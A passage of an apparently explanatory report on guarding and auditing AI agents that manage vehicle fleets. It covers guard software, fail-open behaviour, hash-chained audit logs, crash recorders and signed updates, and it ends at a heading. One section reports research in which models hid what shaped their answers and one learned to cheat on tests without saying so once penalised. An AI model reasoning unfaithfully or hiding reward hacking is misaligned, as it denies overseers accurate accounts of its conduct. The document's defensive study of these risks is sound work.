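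The guard checks the state that the proposed actions would produce, so it also catches violations that the agent is about to create. If the agent proposes to open all the windows to 50 percent with the air conditioning on, the guard flags a violation even though the windows are still closed. When the guard cannot predict an action's effect, it marks the affected value as unknown.

The same method could keep an agent from locking owners out. If a rule required every car to keep at least one working way in, the guard would stop an agent that had blocked the phone app from also disabling the key cards.

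AgentGuardUtil's measured benefit is modest. With it, the agent solved 16 of 30 hidden tasks in all three attempts (53.3 percent), compared with 15 (50.0 percent) for the organisers' baseline. The gain was larger for tasks solved at least once, from 20 (66.7 percent) to 24 (80.0 percent). The agent used Claude Opus 4.8, but the paper does not name the baseline's model, so part of the gain may come from a difference in models rather than from the guard.

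It was also slow, taking 19.2 seconds per turn compared with 3.2. A driver who wants the windscreen demisted would not wait that long, but an agent in a security operations centre could. Much of the delay probably comes from repeated calls to language models, since checking a few window positions takes almost no time.

Matveev's entry in another track of the competition supports this explanation. He built the rules into the tools, so the tool that switches on the fog lights always applies the fog-light rule. His system solved 18 of the 30 tasks in all three attempts, while the baseline on the same model solved 4. Its median time per task was 3.1 seconds, compared with 5.0 for the baseline.

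Matveev's system and the runner-up in that track both succeeded in 57 of 90 attempts, but the runner-up solved 23 tasks at least once and only 15 every time. Matveev's system solved just 20 at least once, so his coded rules seem to have made it more consistent while preventing some lucky successes. When he replaced the model with the stronger GPT-5.5, the system solved 23 tasks at least once but still only 18 every time.

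Besides changing the rules, Matveev had his agent write short programs that make many tool calls at once, and his results do not separate the effects of the two changes. These programs run in the same worker process as the connection to the tools. That is fine for a competition, but a carmaker should run the rules where the agent's code cannot access them.

### What a "yes" proves

Some CAR-bench policies require the driver's consent, for example before opening a window beyond 25 percent while the air conditioning is on. AgentGuardUtil searches the conversation for a question and a "yes", and blocks the action if it finds neither. But Bouchekir and colleagues point out that code cannot determine whether the agent should have asked a question. They leave that judgment to a language model, which is sometimes wrong. Ambiguous requests were their weakest category, with 4 out of 10 solved every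 time.

In another sunroof example from CAR-bench, it is raining and −9°C, and a driver asks the agent to open the sunroof without specifying how far. The agent asks whether the driver really wants this in the rain, and the driver says yes. The agent then opens the sunroof completely, although the driver's stored preference is halfway. A guard that checked only for consent would have allowed this, because the driver had agreed to open the sunroof.

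An approver in a security operations centre could give an equally meaningless "yes". The guard can verify that two engineers approved the gateway configuration, but it cannot detect that the agent should first have asked the supplier about a test that night unless someone has written a rule requiring that question.

Often, though, a guard can work without interpreting anyone's intention. Lynk & Co's fix, for example, prevents a request from turning off a moving car's headlights, however the driver phrases it. Carmakers should therefore base as many rules as possible on the state of the car rather than the driver's intention.

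### When the guard itself fails

A guard is software and can crash. It fails open if the crash lets the agent's action through, and fails safe if the crash leaves the car in the least dangerous state available.

AgentGuardUtil fails open. If one of its 25 coded checks hits an internal error, the system ignores that check so that it never blocks a good draft. This makes sense in a competition, where blocking a good draft loses points. In a real car, the headlight check might hit an error because the speed reading is missing, and the headlights would then turn off at 120 km/h.

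The published algorithm has another gap. If a draft still breaks a rule after the agent has used up its normal revisions, the agent gets one more try, and the system releases the result without checking it. A vehicle guard should check this last revision too, and refuse the action if the check fails.

Translating policies into code can also fail without anyone noticing. If AgentGuardUtil cannot validate the command that a rule would require, it downgrades the rule to advice, which the agent sees only if a language model confirms it. For a fleet, engineers should therefore read and test the translated rules before release to catch any that are missing.

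Refusing every action when the guard fails is not always safe either. After a crash, a guard that cannot read the speed should not keep the doors locked. In the attack that spreads through the phone-unlocking service, if the guard is offline at 2.10 a.m. and the block is refused, the intruder could reach thousands more cars. The maker has to choose the safe result for each action in advance. Headlights should stay on, and a gateway should usually keep its old configuration. A simple backup program that can do nothing else could apply the block. The driver's physical switches should work whatever the guard does, and any guard failure should alert someone, waking them if necessary.

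### Guarding an agent that responds to attacks

*CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that closely resembles the agent in the security operations centre. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich designed it to find weaknesses in vehicle software, logs and network layouts and then respond. One agent chooses a response tier (none, soft, moderate or hard). Another component turns the tier into steps, mostly from a fixed playbook, and a guard checks each step before it runs.

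The guard checks four security properties. Task alignment means the goal is on a list of allowed goals, and action alignment means the type of action suits the goal. Source authorisation means every input behind the action comes from an authenticated source, and data isolation means the action writes only to trusted destinations. A separate language model can also refuse an action if it judges that the action does not serve the goal, but it cannot overrule a refusal.

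None of these properties covers whether the car is moving. Immobilising a car serves the goal of containing an attack, so a command to immobilise a car driving on a motorway could pass all four checks. A carmaker would have to add checks for the vehicle's state and the severity of a mistake.

The published experiment tests only how well the system finds flaws in code. The researchers planted 47 flaws in nine pieces of software modelled on real ECUs, including a gateway and an update program. Fixed rules found 16 (34 percent). With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the system found about 33 (70 percent). A current model might well find more. The system raised no false alarms on two clean files, but two are too few to predict how it would do on a carmaker's whole code base.

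Petrovic and colleagues report no test in which the guard had to stop an unsafe action. They nevertheless claim in their conclusion that the system "never commits an unsafe action without approval". The system is designed to work this way, but the detection results neither support nor contradict the claim.

When the guard refuses an action or a plan fails, the system plans again with a response at least one tier higher. This is reasonable after a failure, because an attack that survives a mild response may need a stronger one. Escalating after a refusal could be dangerous in a fleet, because a refusal usually means that the evidence or authority for the action was missing, and a stronger action needs more of both.

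Suppose the agent proposes the new gateway configuration as a moderate response, and the guard refuses because a suspect gateway is not a trusted destination. The system then moves up to the hard tier, and the agent proposes immobilising the cars. The guard checks this proposal too, so the refusal does not automatically lead to harm. But each refusal pushes the agent towards actions where a gap in the rules would do the most damage. After a refusal, the agent should stay at the same tier or go lower unless a person decides to go higher.

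When the model that chooses the tier returns an unreadable answer, the system selects "none", which the paper describes as failing safe. This avoids stopping a car by mistake, but it lets a real attack continue. Alerting an analyst would be a better default.

### Removing steps from a plan

Barbieri and colleagues provide better evidence that a guard can enforce approval rules, although it comes from a bank-like office network rather than vehicles. Their guard reads a response plan before an analyst sees it. It can add a mandatory step, add a prerequisite, such as saving evidence before restoring a computer, or remove a step that lacks approval.

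Across 800 plans, the guard removed 466 unapproved actions: 431 that would have restored a computer and 35 that would have isolated one from the network. The models only wrote plans, so nobody knows whether any of these actions would have done harm. The rules about mandatory steps and their order did not apply to any of the 200 incidents, so the study provides evidence only about approvals.

The researchers also report that the guard never removed an action that the firm's analysts had taken in the same incident. This is little evidence that the guard is harmless, because the test could hardly have had a different result. There were no approval logs, so the researchers inferred approvals from the analysts' recorded tasks, which meant that actions the analysts had taken counted as approved. The guard removed 431 restorations and 35 isolations, exactly as many of each as the models had proposed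 and the analysts had not carried out.

Removing a step from a plan can create a new problem. An agent might plan to block the phone app and then activate a backup code so that owners can still open their cars. If only the second step needs approval, a guard that deletes it locks the owners out. The guard should either check the shortened plan again or send the whole plan to a person. SOCpilot has a setting that refers unapproved actions to a human, which would suit a carmaker better than deletion. The analyst would also see that the agent had proposed immobilising 40,000 cars, which is worth knowing even if the guard stopped it.

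### Which rules can code decide?

Matveev proposes putting a decision in code when it follows automatically from established facts, and leaving it to the model, or in a vehicle's case to a person, when someone has to interpret a request. Automatic checks in other fields do well on rules of the first kind. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites the systems AgentSpec, which prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions by programming agents, and Agent-C, which followed its rules perfectly in simulated shops and airlines.

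For vehicles, the facts a check relies on also have to be reliable. "Never immobilise a moving car" is an easy rule to code, but a guard on the maker's servers may depend on the suspect gateway for the car's speed. The rule should therefore be enforced inside the car, where an ECU can read the wheel sensors directly.

| Question | Who can decide? |
|---|---|
| Is the car moving? | Code in the car, using its own sensors |
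| Have agents changed more than 100 cars this week? | Code on the servers, with a running total for all agents |
| Did two authorised people approve this exact file? | Code on the servers |
| Has the one-hour block expired? | Code on the servers, with a timer |
| Would the owner still have a way into the car? | Code, if the maker's records of keys and cards are correct |
| Could the new gateway rules block a message that the brakes need? | Code for the known messages, and an engineer for anything the test bench does not cover |
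| Is this an intruder or a faulty test tool? | A person, with evidence from the agent |
| Did the driver mean the headlights? | Nobody can be certain, so code keeps them on while the car is moving in the dark |

Code also enforces a badly written rule exactly as written. The fog-light policy that Kirmayr and colleagues published requires the driver's explicit confirmation unless there is a thunderstorm or hail. The exceptions don't include fog, so a guard following the policy literally would make the driver confirm the fog lights in fog. A human assistant would probably notice the mistake and ignore the rule, but a guard will repeat it in every car until an engineer corrects the list.

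## What must the audit trail record, and why should anyone trust it?

After an accident, investigators have to find out whether the agent misread its evidence, a guard allowed something it should have refused, or an engineer approved a bad plan. They can determine this from an audit trail only if it includes what the agent read, what the approvers saw, and the command that reached the cars. Investigators can use cryptography to detect later changes to the records, but not to confirm that the records were true when they were made, so they also need evidence from outside the maker's servers, such as data from the cars themselves.

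### The questions an investigator asks

An investigator would first ask who gave the agent its goal and how they worded it. If the instruction was to contain intrusions, a new configuration was within the agent's task. If it was only to investigate them, the agent exceeded its task, even if the configuration worked.

The log must also record the exact versions of the model, the prompt and the guard's rules, because all three may have changed by the time anyone investigates. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework from IBM, proposes logging each version of the rules so that auditors can examine the rules as well as the agent. If a command went to 500 cars, for example, investigators need to know whether the rules in force at the time allowed that many.

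The audit trail's record of what the agent read should include the agent's own memory. Al-Refai and colleagues list documented memory updates among the conditions for holding an agent accountable. An agent that saved the note "Sunday-night diagnostic requests are supplier tests" last month might dismiss a real intrusion because of it. If the audit trail omitted the note, the agent's decision would look inexplicable.

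A complete list of what the agent read also shows what it failed to check. Bilal and colleagues recommend treating an agent's tool use as an output to be assessed, partly to judge whether the evidence justified the action. In the example, the trail should show whether the agent tried to consult the supplier's test schedule.

For each approval, the trail needs a copy of the screen the approver saw, how long the decision took and the number of requests waiting. It should also include refusals, unanswered requests and periods when the guard was offline. Khan and colleagues would log whether a person approved, changed or denied each proposal. They would use the totals to monitor how often people override the agent, which a log of only successful actions could not show.

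### A sample record for the gateway change

Suppose two engineers approve the new configuration for five parked cars. The record might look like this, with local times two hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC):

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which incident is this? | Incident 7731, Sunday 4 October 2026 |
| Who set the goal? | Head of the operations centre: "Investigate gateway anomalies and propose containment", version 12 |
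| What was running? | Agent SOC-3, with the exact versions of its model, prompt and tools; guard rules, version 88 |
| What did the agent read? | Logs from 60 gateways, 01:10 to 02:05; no memory notes; supplier's test schedule requested at 02:09, no answer |
| What did it propose? | At 02:14, send configuration GW-7.3 to five named cars |
| Which checks ran? | Permission, file identity and batch size passed at 02:15; all five cars parked at 02:15 and again at 02:46, according to their wheel sensors |
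| Who approved, and on what evidence? | Engineer A at 02:41 after six minutes; Engineer B at 02:46 after four minutes; copies of both screens; two other requests waiting |
| What did the system execute? | Command 9F2C sent to five cars at 02:47:10, valid for 60 seconds |
| How did the vehicles respond? | Four applied the rules, and the ECUs behind their gateways still received their messages; the fifth did not answer and restored its old configuration at 02:57 |
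| What happened next? | The guard cancelled the next stage at 02:58 and alerted both engineers |

In a real system, these rows would be separate entries with the same incident number, written as each event occurs. The guard should write the entries for checks and commands, and the approval system should write the entries for approvals. The agent supplies its proposal but should have no other access to the log, because an agent that writes its own entries could leave out its mistakes. If an entry is wrong, someone adds a correction and leaves the original in place.

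The maker also has to keep the material itself, not just file and version names. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so running the agent again may not reproduce its decision. The provider may also have retired the version of the model the agent used by the time a case goes to trial.

### Should the log include the agent's reasoning?

Many models write out reasoning before they act. In the example, the agent might write that it ruled out a faulty test tool because the requests came from too many regions. This text could save investigators days of work, but it may not describe what led to the decision.

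In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models questions with hints at the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed that the hint had changed the answer.

Training can make the reasoning even less useful. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model they trained on programming tasks sometimes wrote openly about cheating on the tests. When they penalised it for writing this, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. These experiments used older models, so the rates may not apply to a current agent. But the OpenAI result is a reason for carmakers not to train agents to produce reasoning that looks good in an audit.

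The carmaker may not receive the full reasoning, since some providers return only a summary written by a model. The log should label such text as a summary. An end-to-end driving system, which uses a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions, may have no written reasoning to log. A Japanese paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists concerns about such systems, including limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficult accident investigations.

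Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that people can test. If the agent writes that it found no supplier test in the schedule, investigators can check the log of tool calls to see whether it opened the schedule. They can also rerun the case several times with a test added to the schedule. If the agent proposes the same configuration each time, the schedule probably had little effect on its decision.

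The log should therefore include the agent's account of its reasoning, but keep it separate from the facts that other programs recorded. Investigators can use that account to find leads, but they should not accept "I confirmed that the cars were parked" as evidence that they were.

### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whatever the length of the input, and nobody has publicly shown two different inputs with the same result.

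A hash can show that a record has changed, but someone who can edit the record may also be able to replace its hash. A hash chain makes this harder by calculating each record's hash from its contents and the previous record's hash. Anyone who changes one record then has to recalculate every hash after it.

A toy version shows how this works. The fingerprint starts at 0. Each record's fingerprint is the last three digits of the previous fingerprint times 37 plus the number in the record. Suppose the agent flags 60 gateways and the engineers approve a change to 5 cars, but a fault in the guard sends it to 500 cars. An employee later changes the approval record from 5 to 500 to hide the fault.

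| Record | Number in the record | Original fingerprint | Correct fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags gateways | 60 | 060 | 060 |
| Engineers approve cars | 5, later changed to 500 | 225 | 720 |
| System sends the command | 500 | 825 | 140 |

The original fingerprint of the approval is 225 because 60 × 37 + 5 = 2,225. After the change, the calculation gives 2,720, so the fingerprint should be 720. If the employee leaves 225 in place, anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch. If the employee replaces it with 720, the last record's fingerprint should be 140 instead of 825, because 720 × 37 + 500 = 27,140. The employee could replace that fingerprint too, which would make the altered chain consistent, but someone who had kept a copy of the original 825 could still tell that the history had changed.

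The toy method is too weak for real use. Changing the approval from 5 to 1,005 cars, for example, would leave every fingerprint the same. With SHA-256, no known computer could find such a substitute.

### Signatures, trees and outside copies

A digital signature makes it harder to rebuild the whole chain. The log server signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee who can edit the log but not use the secret key cannot produce valid signatures for altered entries. The maker should therefore keep the key in separate hardware that signs new entries only in order. An administrator who controls both the log and this hardware could still rewrite everything.

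A Merkle tree makes large logs easier to check. For eight records, the log server hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that one record is in the tree, the server supplies only three other hashes, because the verifier can calculate the rest of the path to the root. For a log with about a million records, the proof needs only 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

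A Merkle tree lets a maker give a court one record and prove that it belongs to the log without revealing the other records. It also lets the server prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order. Public logs of website security certificates already use Merkle trees for both purposes.

The maker can regularly send the latest root to an outside party, such as an auditor or the approval authority, without revealing anything useful about the records. If the maker later rewrites its log, even completely, the new root will not match the outside copy. Sending roots to two parties who compare them also keeps the maker from showing each a different history.

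If the maker sends a root once an hour, someone could rewrite up to an hour of entries without being caught. The guard should therefore wait for the outside party's receipt before it sends the command for the gateway change. This would add little delay, because the process already waits half an hour for two engineers. The emergency block on unlocking by phone should go ahead even if the outside party is offline, with the receipt to follow.

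### False entries and missing ones

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a compromised gateway reports that a moving car is parked, the log will preserve the false report intact. The trail should therefore record the source of the information in each entry. "Parked, according to the gateway" is weaker evidence than "parked, according to the wheel sensors", unless the sensor reading also passed through the gateway unprotected.

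Commands that were never recorded are even harder to detect. A hash chain reveals the removal of an old record because the hashes that follow no longer match. But if an agent finds a way to send a command without creating a record, all the hashes still match. Numbering the entries does not help either, because the command never gets a number and so leaves no gap in the sequence.

A maker can reduce this risk by requiring each command to carry proof that it is already in the log. Cars would reject commands without that proof. This would stop an agent that found a second route to the cars, but not one that could also create false log entries.

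The maker can also compare its log with the cars' own records. If the cars recorded 505 configuration changes in a week and the log contains 500, either five changes came from somewhere else or the log is incomplete. The comparison works only if the cars keep the necessary records, which current rules on vehicle recorders do not ensure.

### What the car records

An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as the car's speed, the use of the brakes and the force of the impact. UN Regulation 160 applies to these recorders in passenger cars and light vans but, according to the text on EUR-Lex, does not cover the vehicle identification number, location, driver information, or the date and time of the event. This protects privacy, but a recorder's file may not show which car it came from or when the event happened.

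The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) is a separate recorder for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). Its main purposes are to monitor safety and show when the ADS was in control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party agreed that the data could also serve other purposes, including liability, but that this was not the primary goal. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) also lists incident investigation as a purpose.

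The ADS rules adopted in June 2026 require a DSSAD so that safety-relevant data is "recorded and available for oversight" (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of data. The first is a list of time-stamped events, such as turning the system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, or starting a fallback response. The second is continuous data around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's movements and sensor information.

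In spring 2026, the group drafting the rules also accepted a proposal to require images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The images would show investigators what was in front of the vehicle, but not whether an agent had sent the vehicle a command a minute earlier.

In February 2026, as the rules neared adoption, the working group on recorders still had not agreed on fire-resistant storage and postponed a decision on how EDR requirements should apply to automated vehicles, according to its notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). Without fire-resistant storage, a battery fire could destroy the data if no copy existed outside the car.

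According to GlobalAutoRegs, associations of carmakers and suppliers argued in May 2026 that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for recording in heavy vehicles if the recorder has to store continuous data over several months. Lorries often brake hard without crashing, and each false trigger takes up storage. The associations want a more reliable sign of a collision, but a stricter trigger could miss a harmful command that did not lead to one.

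These recorders miss most of what an agent does in the back end:

| Agent's action | What the car's recorder would probably show | What only the back end can show |
|---|---|---|
| Alert an analyst | Nothing | The alert and the evidence behind it |
| Block unlocking by phone | Nothing | Which owners lost access, when and why |
| Send a gateway configuration | Nothing, unless a trigger such as a crash follows | The file, the checks and the approvals |
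| Prevent a parked car from starting | Nothing | The command and who allowed it |
| Disable an automated driving feature | That the feature switched off or the vehicle began a fallback | Who ordered it and on what evidence |

Remote termination may become easier to trace. A British paper of September 2026 lists it as one reason an automated vehicle may have to stop or enter another lower-risk state. The paper also discusses what the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) should record afterwards, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A useful entry would include an identifier linking it to the command in the back end.

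### Joining the car's record to the maker's

To join the two records, an investigator must know that they concern the same car, the same command and the same moment. The simplest way is to give each command a random identifier, such as 9F2C in the sample record, and store it both in the back end and in the car. The car should also store the hash of the file it installed, so that nobody can confuse two versions of a configuration.

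Time is harder to establish because the car's clock and the back end's clock may disagree. Suppose the back end sends a command at 02:47:10.0 and receives the reply at 02:47:10.8. According to the reply, the car's clock read 02:47:13.4 when the command arrived. If the command and the reply took equally long to travel, the command arrived at 02:47:10.4, so the car's clock is 3.0 seconds ahead of the back end's. This estimate is off by at most 0.4 seconds, because the command must have arrived between 02:47:10.0 and 02:47:10.8.

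If the car's recorder then shows a crash at 02:47:16.0, the crash happened at about 02:47:13.0 on the back end's clock, 2.6 seconds after the command arrived. Comparing the two logs' timestamps directly would put the crash six seconds after the back end sent the command. That error could change whether the command appears to have come before or after the driver started braking.

Local time can cause larger errors. On Sunday 25 October 2026, clocks in the EU go back from 3 a.m. to 2 a.m., so 2.30 a.m. occurs twice that night. Every entry should therefore give the time in UTC, or the local time with its offset from UTC.

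If an EDR doesn't record the date, investigators need another way to link its crash record to a command. American rules require EDRs to store how many times the ignition had been switched on before the crash. If the car reported the same count with each command, investigators could at least tell whether the command and the crash happened on the same journey. The ECU that creates these reports should sign them, because a compromised gateway could alter them in transit.

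### Benavides v. Tesla

A good record is of little use if only one side in a lawsuit can find it. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

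The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. During the lawsuit, Tesla said it could not find the data. A specialist hired by the plaintiffs recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the data on its servers. It denied hiding the data on purpose and called its handling of the matter a mistake.

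In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict was about Autopilot and Tesla's warnings, not how Tesla had stored the data. The crash involved no AI agent of the kind discussed here and happened long before the DSSAD rules.

The case still shows a weakness that a hash chain would not fix, because the plaintiffs had to prove that the data existed, not that someone had altered it. If the car had kept a receipt with the upload time and the file's hash, they would have known what to ask for. If an outside party had also held the hash, the plaintiffs could have checked that the file Tesla eventually produced was the original.

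The new ADS rules may not prevent a similar dispute. DSSAD data must be easy to retrieve through a publicly standardised interface, but the maker may store it on or off the vehicle, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. If a maker stores the data only on its own servers, an injured person still depends on the maker to produce it. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, but the injured person must first know roughly what to request.

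### How much to keep, and for how long

Suppliers and carmakers worry that regulators will ask for too much data. *Shaping the standard*, a statement by the European suppliers' association CLEPA, welcomes the ADS rules but warns that excessive retention under the DSSAD would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicles and slow compliance. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, told NHTSA that parts of the draft global rules could put trade secrets and privacy at risk.

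The cost objection is stronger for images and sensor data than for an agent's audit trail, which is mostly text. If an agent made 100,000 tool calls a day and each record took 20 kilobytes, a year of records would fill about 730 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Copying 10 megabytes of raw logs from each of 40,000 cars every day would fill about 146 terabytes a year, or 200 times as much. The maker should therefore limit the stored inputs to those the agent read.

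Privacy is a better reason to record less. A record that a car was parked at a certain address at 2 a.m. can reveal where its owner sleeps. EU data protection law allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it for its purpose. Under the DSSAD guidance, the times when the ADS was switched on or off are also sensitive, and anyone at the controls can see them only within the limits of data protection rules. For most questions about the gateway change, the log needs to record only that the car was parked, not where.

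The approvers have privacy interests too. A record of how long Engineer B looked at a request could help clear her after an accident, but a manager could also use it to rank employees by speed. In Germany, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A maker could restrict the use of these fields to accident investigations and checks of the approval process.

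The maker can store personal details outside the log, record only their hash in it, and delete the details when the retention period ends. This leaves the log unchanged and the chain intact, because the chain needs only the hashes. The maker should add a long random number to the details before hashing them, and delete that number along with them. Otherwise, someone could hash every possible vehicle identification number from the fleet and look for a match.

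How long a record is kept should depend on the action. Six months may be enough for an agent's routine log searches. The record of a change to a gateway should be kept for at least as long as someone could sue over the change. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, that is normally ten years after the product went on sale, and up to 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. A substantial modification can start a new period. After a crash, the maker should suspend deletion of records for every car that received the same command, since the other four gateways in the example may be the best evidence of what went wrong in the fifth.

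## How can the origin of a command or update be proved?

An audit trail can show afterwards that five cars received a new gateway configuration at 2.47 a.m., but each car needs proof before it accepts the file. It needs proof of origin, which shows that the file is the one the maker released, and proof of authority, which shows that someone entitled to order this change for this car did so. The maker also has to know where the agent's information came from, because an agent acting on a forged service bulletin can send a genuine file with genuine approvals. Mature tools exist for proving the origin of software, but standards for proving an agent's authority are still drafts, and no widely used method tracks information through an agent's work.

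### What a signature on an update proves

A carmaker signs each update, and the car checks the signature with a public key stored in the car's hardware at the factory. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the maker's secret key signed exactly this file, but not who that was, whether anyone reviewed the code, which cars the file is for or whether a newer version exists. An intruder could send a car a genuine update from two years ago to bring back a flaw that the maker has since fixed.

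UN Regulation 156 adds an identifier called the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, so the identifier for steering software is R79SWIN. It represents all the software that matters for the steering approval, however many ECUs run it. The manufacturer must keep a register of the software versions that each identifier covers, with data for checking their integrity. Either an inspector can read the identifier from the car through a standard interface, or the manufacturer declares the software versions.

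An RXSWIN identifies software but does not authenticate it. An inspector who reads the correct R79SWIN knows which software the car should contain, but must compare hashes to check that the car contains it. An RXSWIN also changes only when an update affects the approval, so new gateway rules or an update to a telematics unit like Jeep's could leave every RXSWIN in the car unchanged.

### From source code to signed file

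By autumn 2019, intruders had broken into SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, and were inserting test code into its builds. In February 2020 they added a back door to an update before the company signed it, so the compromised update carried a genuine signature. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed it, by the company's count.

The in-toto framework, which began at New York University, records the steps that come before the final signature. The software's owner signs a list of the required steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs an attestation containing the hashes of its input and output files. Suppose an engineer attests to reviewing source code with hash A, the build server attests that it turned A into a file with hash B, and the test bench attests that it tested B. If someone swaps the source code between review and build, the input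 hash in the build server's attestation will not match A.

A signed build attestation might not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the intruders' program replaced a source file on the build machine during the build, and a compromised build server can sign a false attestation. Building the same source independently on a second server would reveal the difference, but only if the build process produces identical files when neither server is compromised. Many build processes do not.

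Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how far a buyer can rely on provenance records. Version 1.2, from November 2025, has one set of levels for builds and another for source code. Build Level 1 requires only that a provenance record exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service must sign it. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent the build's own instructions from accessing the signing key. A carmaker that uses coding agents should want Level 3, because an agent that can edit a build script might otherwise gain access to the key that signs the record of its own work.

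The highest source level requires two trusted people to agree to each change. An employee who writes the code can count as one of the two. An agent is not a person, so on a natural reading its code needs two human reviewers.

### Marking code that an agent wrote

No vehicle rule requires a maker to record that an agent wrote a piece of code, but tools for doing so exist. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name AI tools in an "Assisted-by" line. It does not let agents add the "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to certify the right to submit the code. Anyone can type these lines, so a record is stronger if the code repository writes it automatically from the account that submitted the change and signs it.

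Suppose the configuration in the example, GW-7.3, is a lockdown setting that a coding agent drafted in September for use in an emergency. Its record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | GW-7.3, with its SHA-256 hash |
| Written by | Agent CODE-2, with the exact model version |
| Requested by | Engineer C |
| Reviewed by | Engineers C and D, each with a signature over the hash of the version they read |
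| Built by | Build server 4, from the reviewed version |
| Tested by | Gateway test bench, with the list of messages it tried |

Reviewers have to sign a hash of the file they approve. If an engineer approves a change and the agent then edits one rule, the signed hash no longer matches the file, and the build server should reject the file.

An agent's involvement can also go unrecorded. If an engineer copies an agent's code into a file and submits it personally, the record will show the engineer as the only author. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that no agent took part, although a mark is good evidence that one did.

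### Two repositories and a stolen key

Uptane, a framework for over-the-air updates that New York University developed with two other American research institutes, is designed on the assumption that attackers will eventually steal a key. It therefore divides the signing between two repositories. The image repository lists every file the maker has released, and staff sign the list with keys kept offline. The director repository determines which car gets which file. It has to respond to cars at any time, so its keys are on a connected server, where an intruder can reach them more easily. An ECU that carries out Uptane's full check installs a file only if both repositories list it with the same hash.

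| Stolen keys | What the thief can do | What the thief cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Director only | Send genuine files to the wrong cars, or in bad combinations | Get a malicious file past an ECU that makes the full check |
| Image repository only | Sign a malicious file | Tell any car to install it |
| Both | Install malicious software | Replace the offline root keys, with which the maker can revoke the stolen ones |

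This suits a maker with an agent in the back end. The agent can propose instructions for the director but should have no access to the image keys. Someone who took over the agent could then still send the wrong genuine file to 40,000 cars, but could not add a file of their own. The drawback is that releasing a new configuration requires the people who hold the offline keys, even at 2 a.m. A maker that wants a fast response has to prepare and sign its emergency configurations beforehand, as with GW-7.3.

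ECUs with little computing power may check only the director's signature and rely on a stronger ECU, the primary, to do the full check first. A gateway or telematics unit is an obvious choice for the primary. If the sixty suspect gateways are primaries, an intruder who controlled them would need only a stolen director key to put malicious software on the simpler ECUs behind them.

Uptane's protection against old software can also block a repair. Jeep's correction restored the previous version, and a car that rejects lower version numbers would not install it. The maker can avoid this by signing the old software again under a new, higher number. The fifth car in the example restored its old configuration by itself, so it should raise its version counter only after the back end has confirmed the new configuration.

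### An identity for the agent

If an agent sends a configuration using an engineer's login, the record will show that the engineer sent it. If the agent shares an account with other programs, the record will show little about which one sent it. An agent therefore needs its own credentials, linked to the person it acts for.

*AI Identity* (2026) describes an existing method, the on-behalf-of token, which is a digital pass that a program presents with each request. To get one, the agent presents its own credential and the user's original token to an authorization server. The new token names the user and the agent in separate fields, which shows the receiving system that SOC-3 is acting for the head of the operations centre. The maker can set the token to expire after ten minutes and limit it to one kind of action. The agent doesn't need to hold the underlying password or key, because a separate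 vault can make the call for it.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and other companies called for separate agent identities, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed in filings to NIST, the American standards agency. Fast revocation matters because a hijacked agent with a valid token can do a lot of damage in ten minutes.

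Delegation gets harder when one agent hands work to another. Suppose SOC-3 may read logs and send configurations, and it asks a second agent to read the logs from sixty gateways. If SOC-3 passes on its own token, the second agent can send configurations too. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that existing token exchange can record the chain of delegation but does not narrow the authority at each step. The authorization server should issue the second agent a token that only allows it to read logs from those sixty gateways.

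*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, covers a proposal that includes a formal argument that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it. A supplier's agent could easily be the unverifiable one. Agents from different companies use Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to exchange messages. Each agent presents a card describing itself, but *AIP* (2026) notes that nothing attests to the identity on the card.

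### Tying an approval to one action

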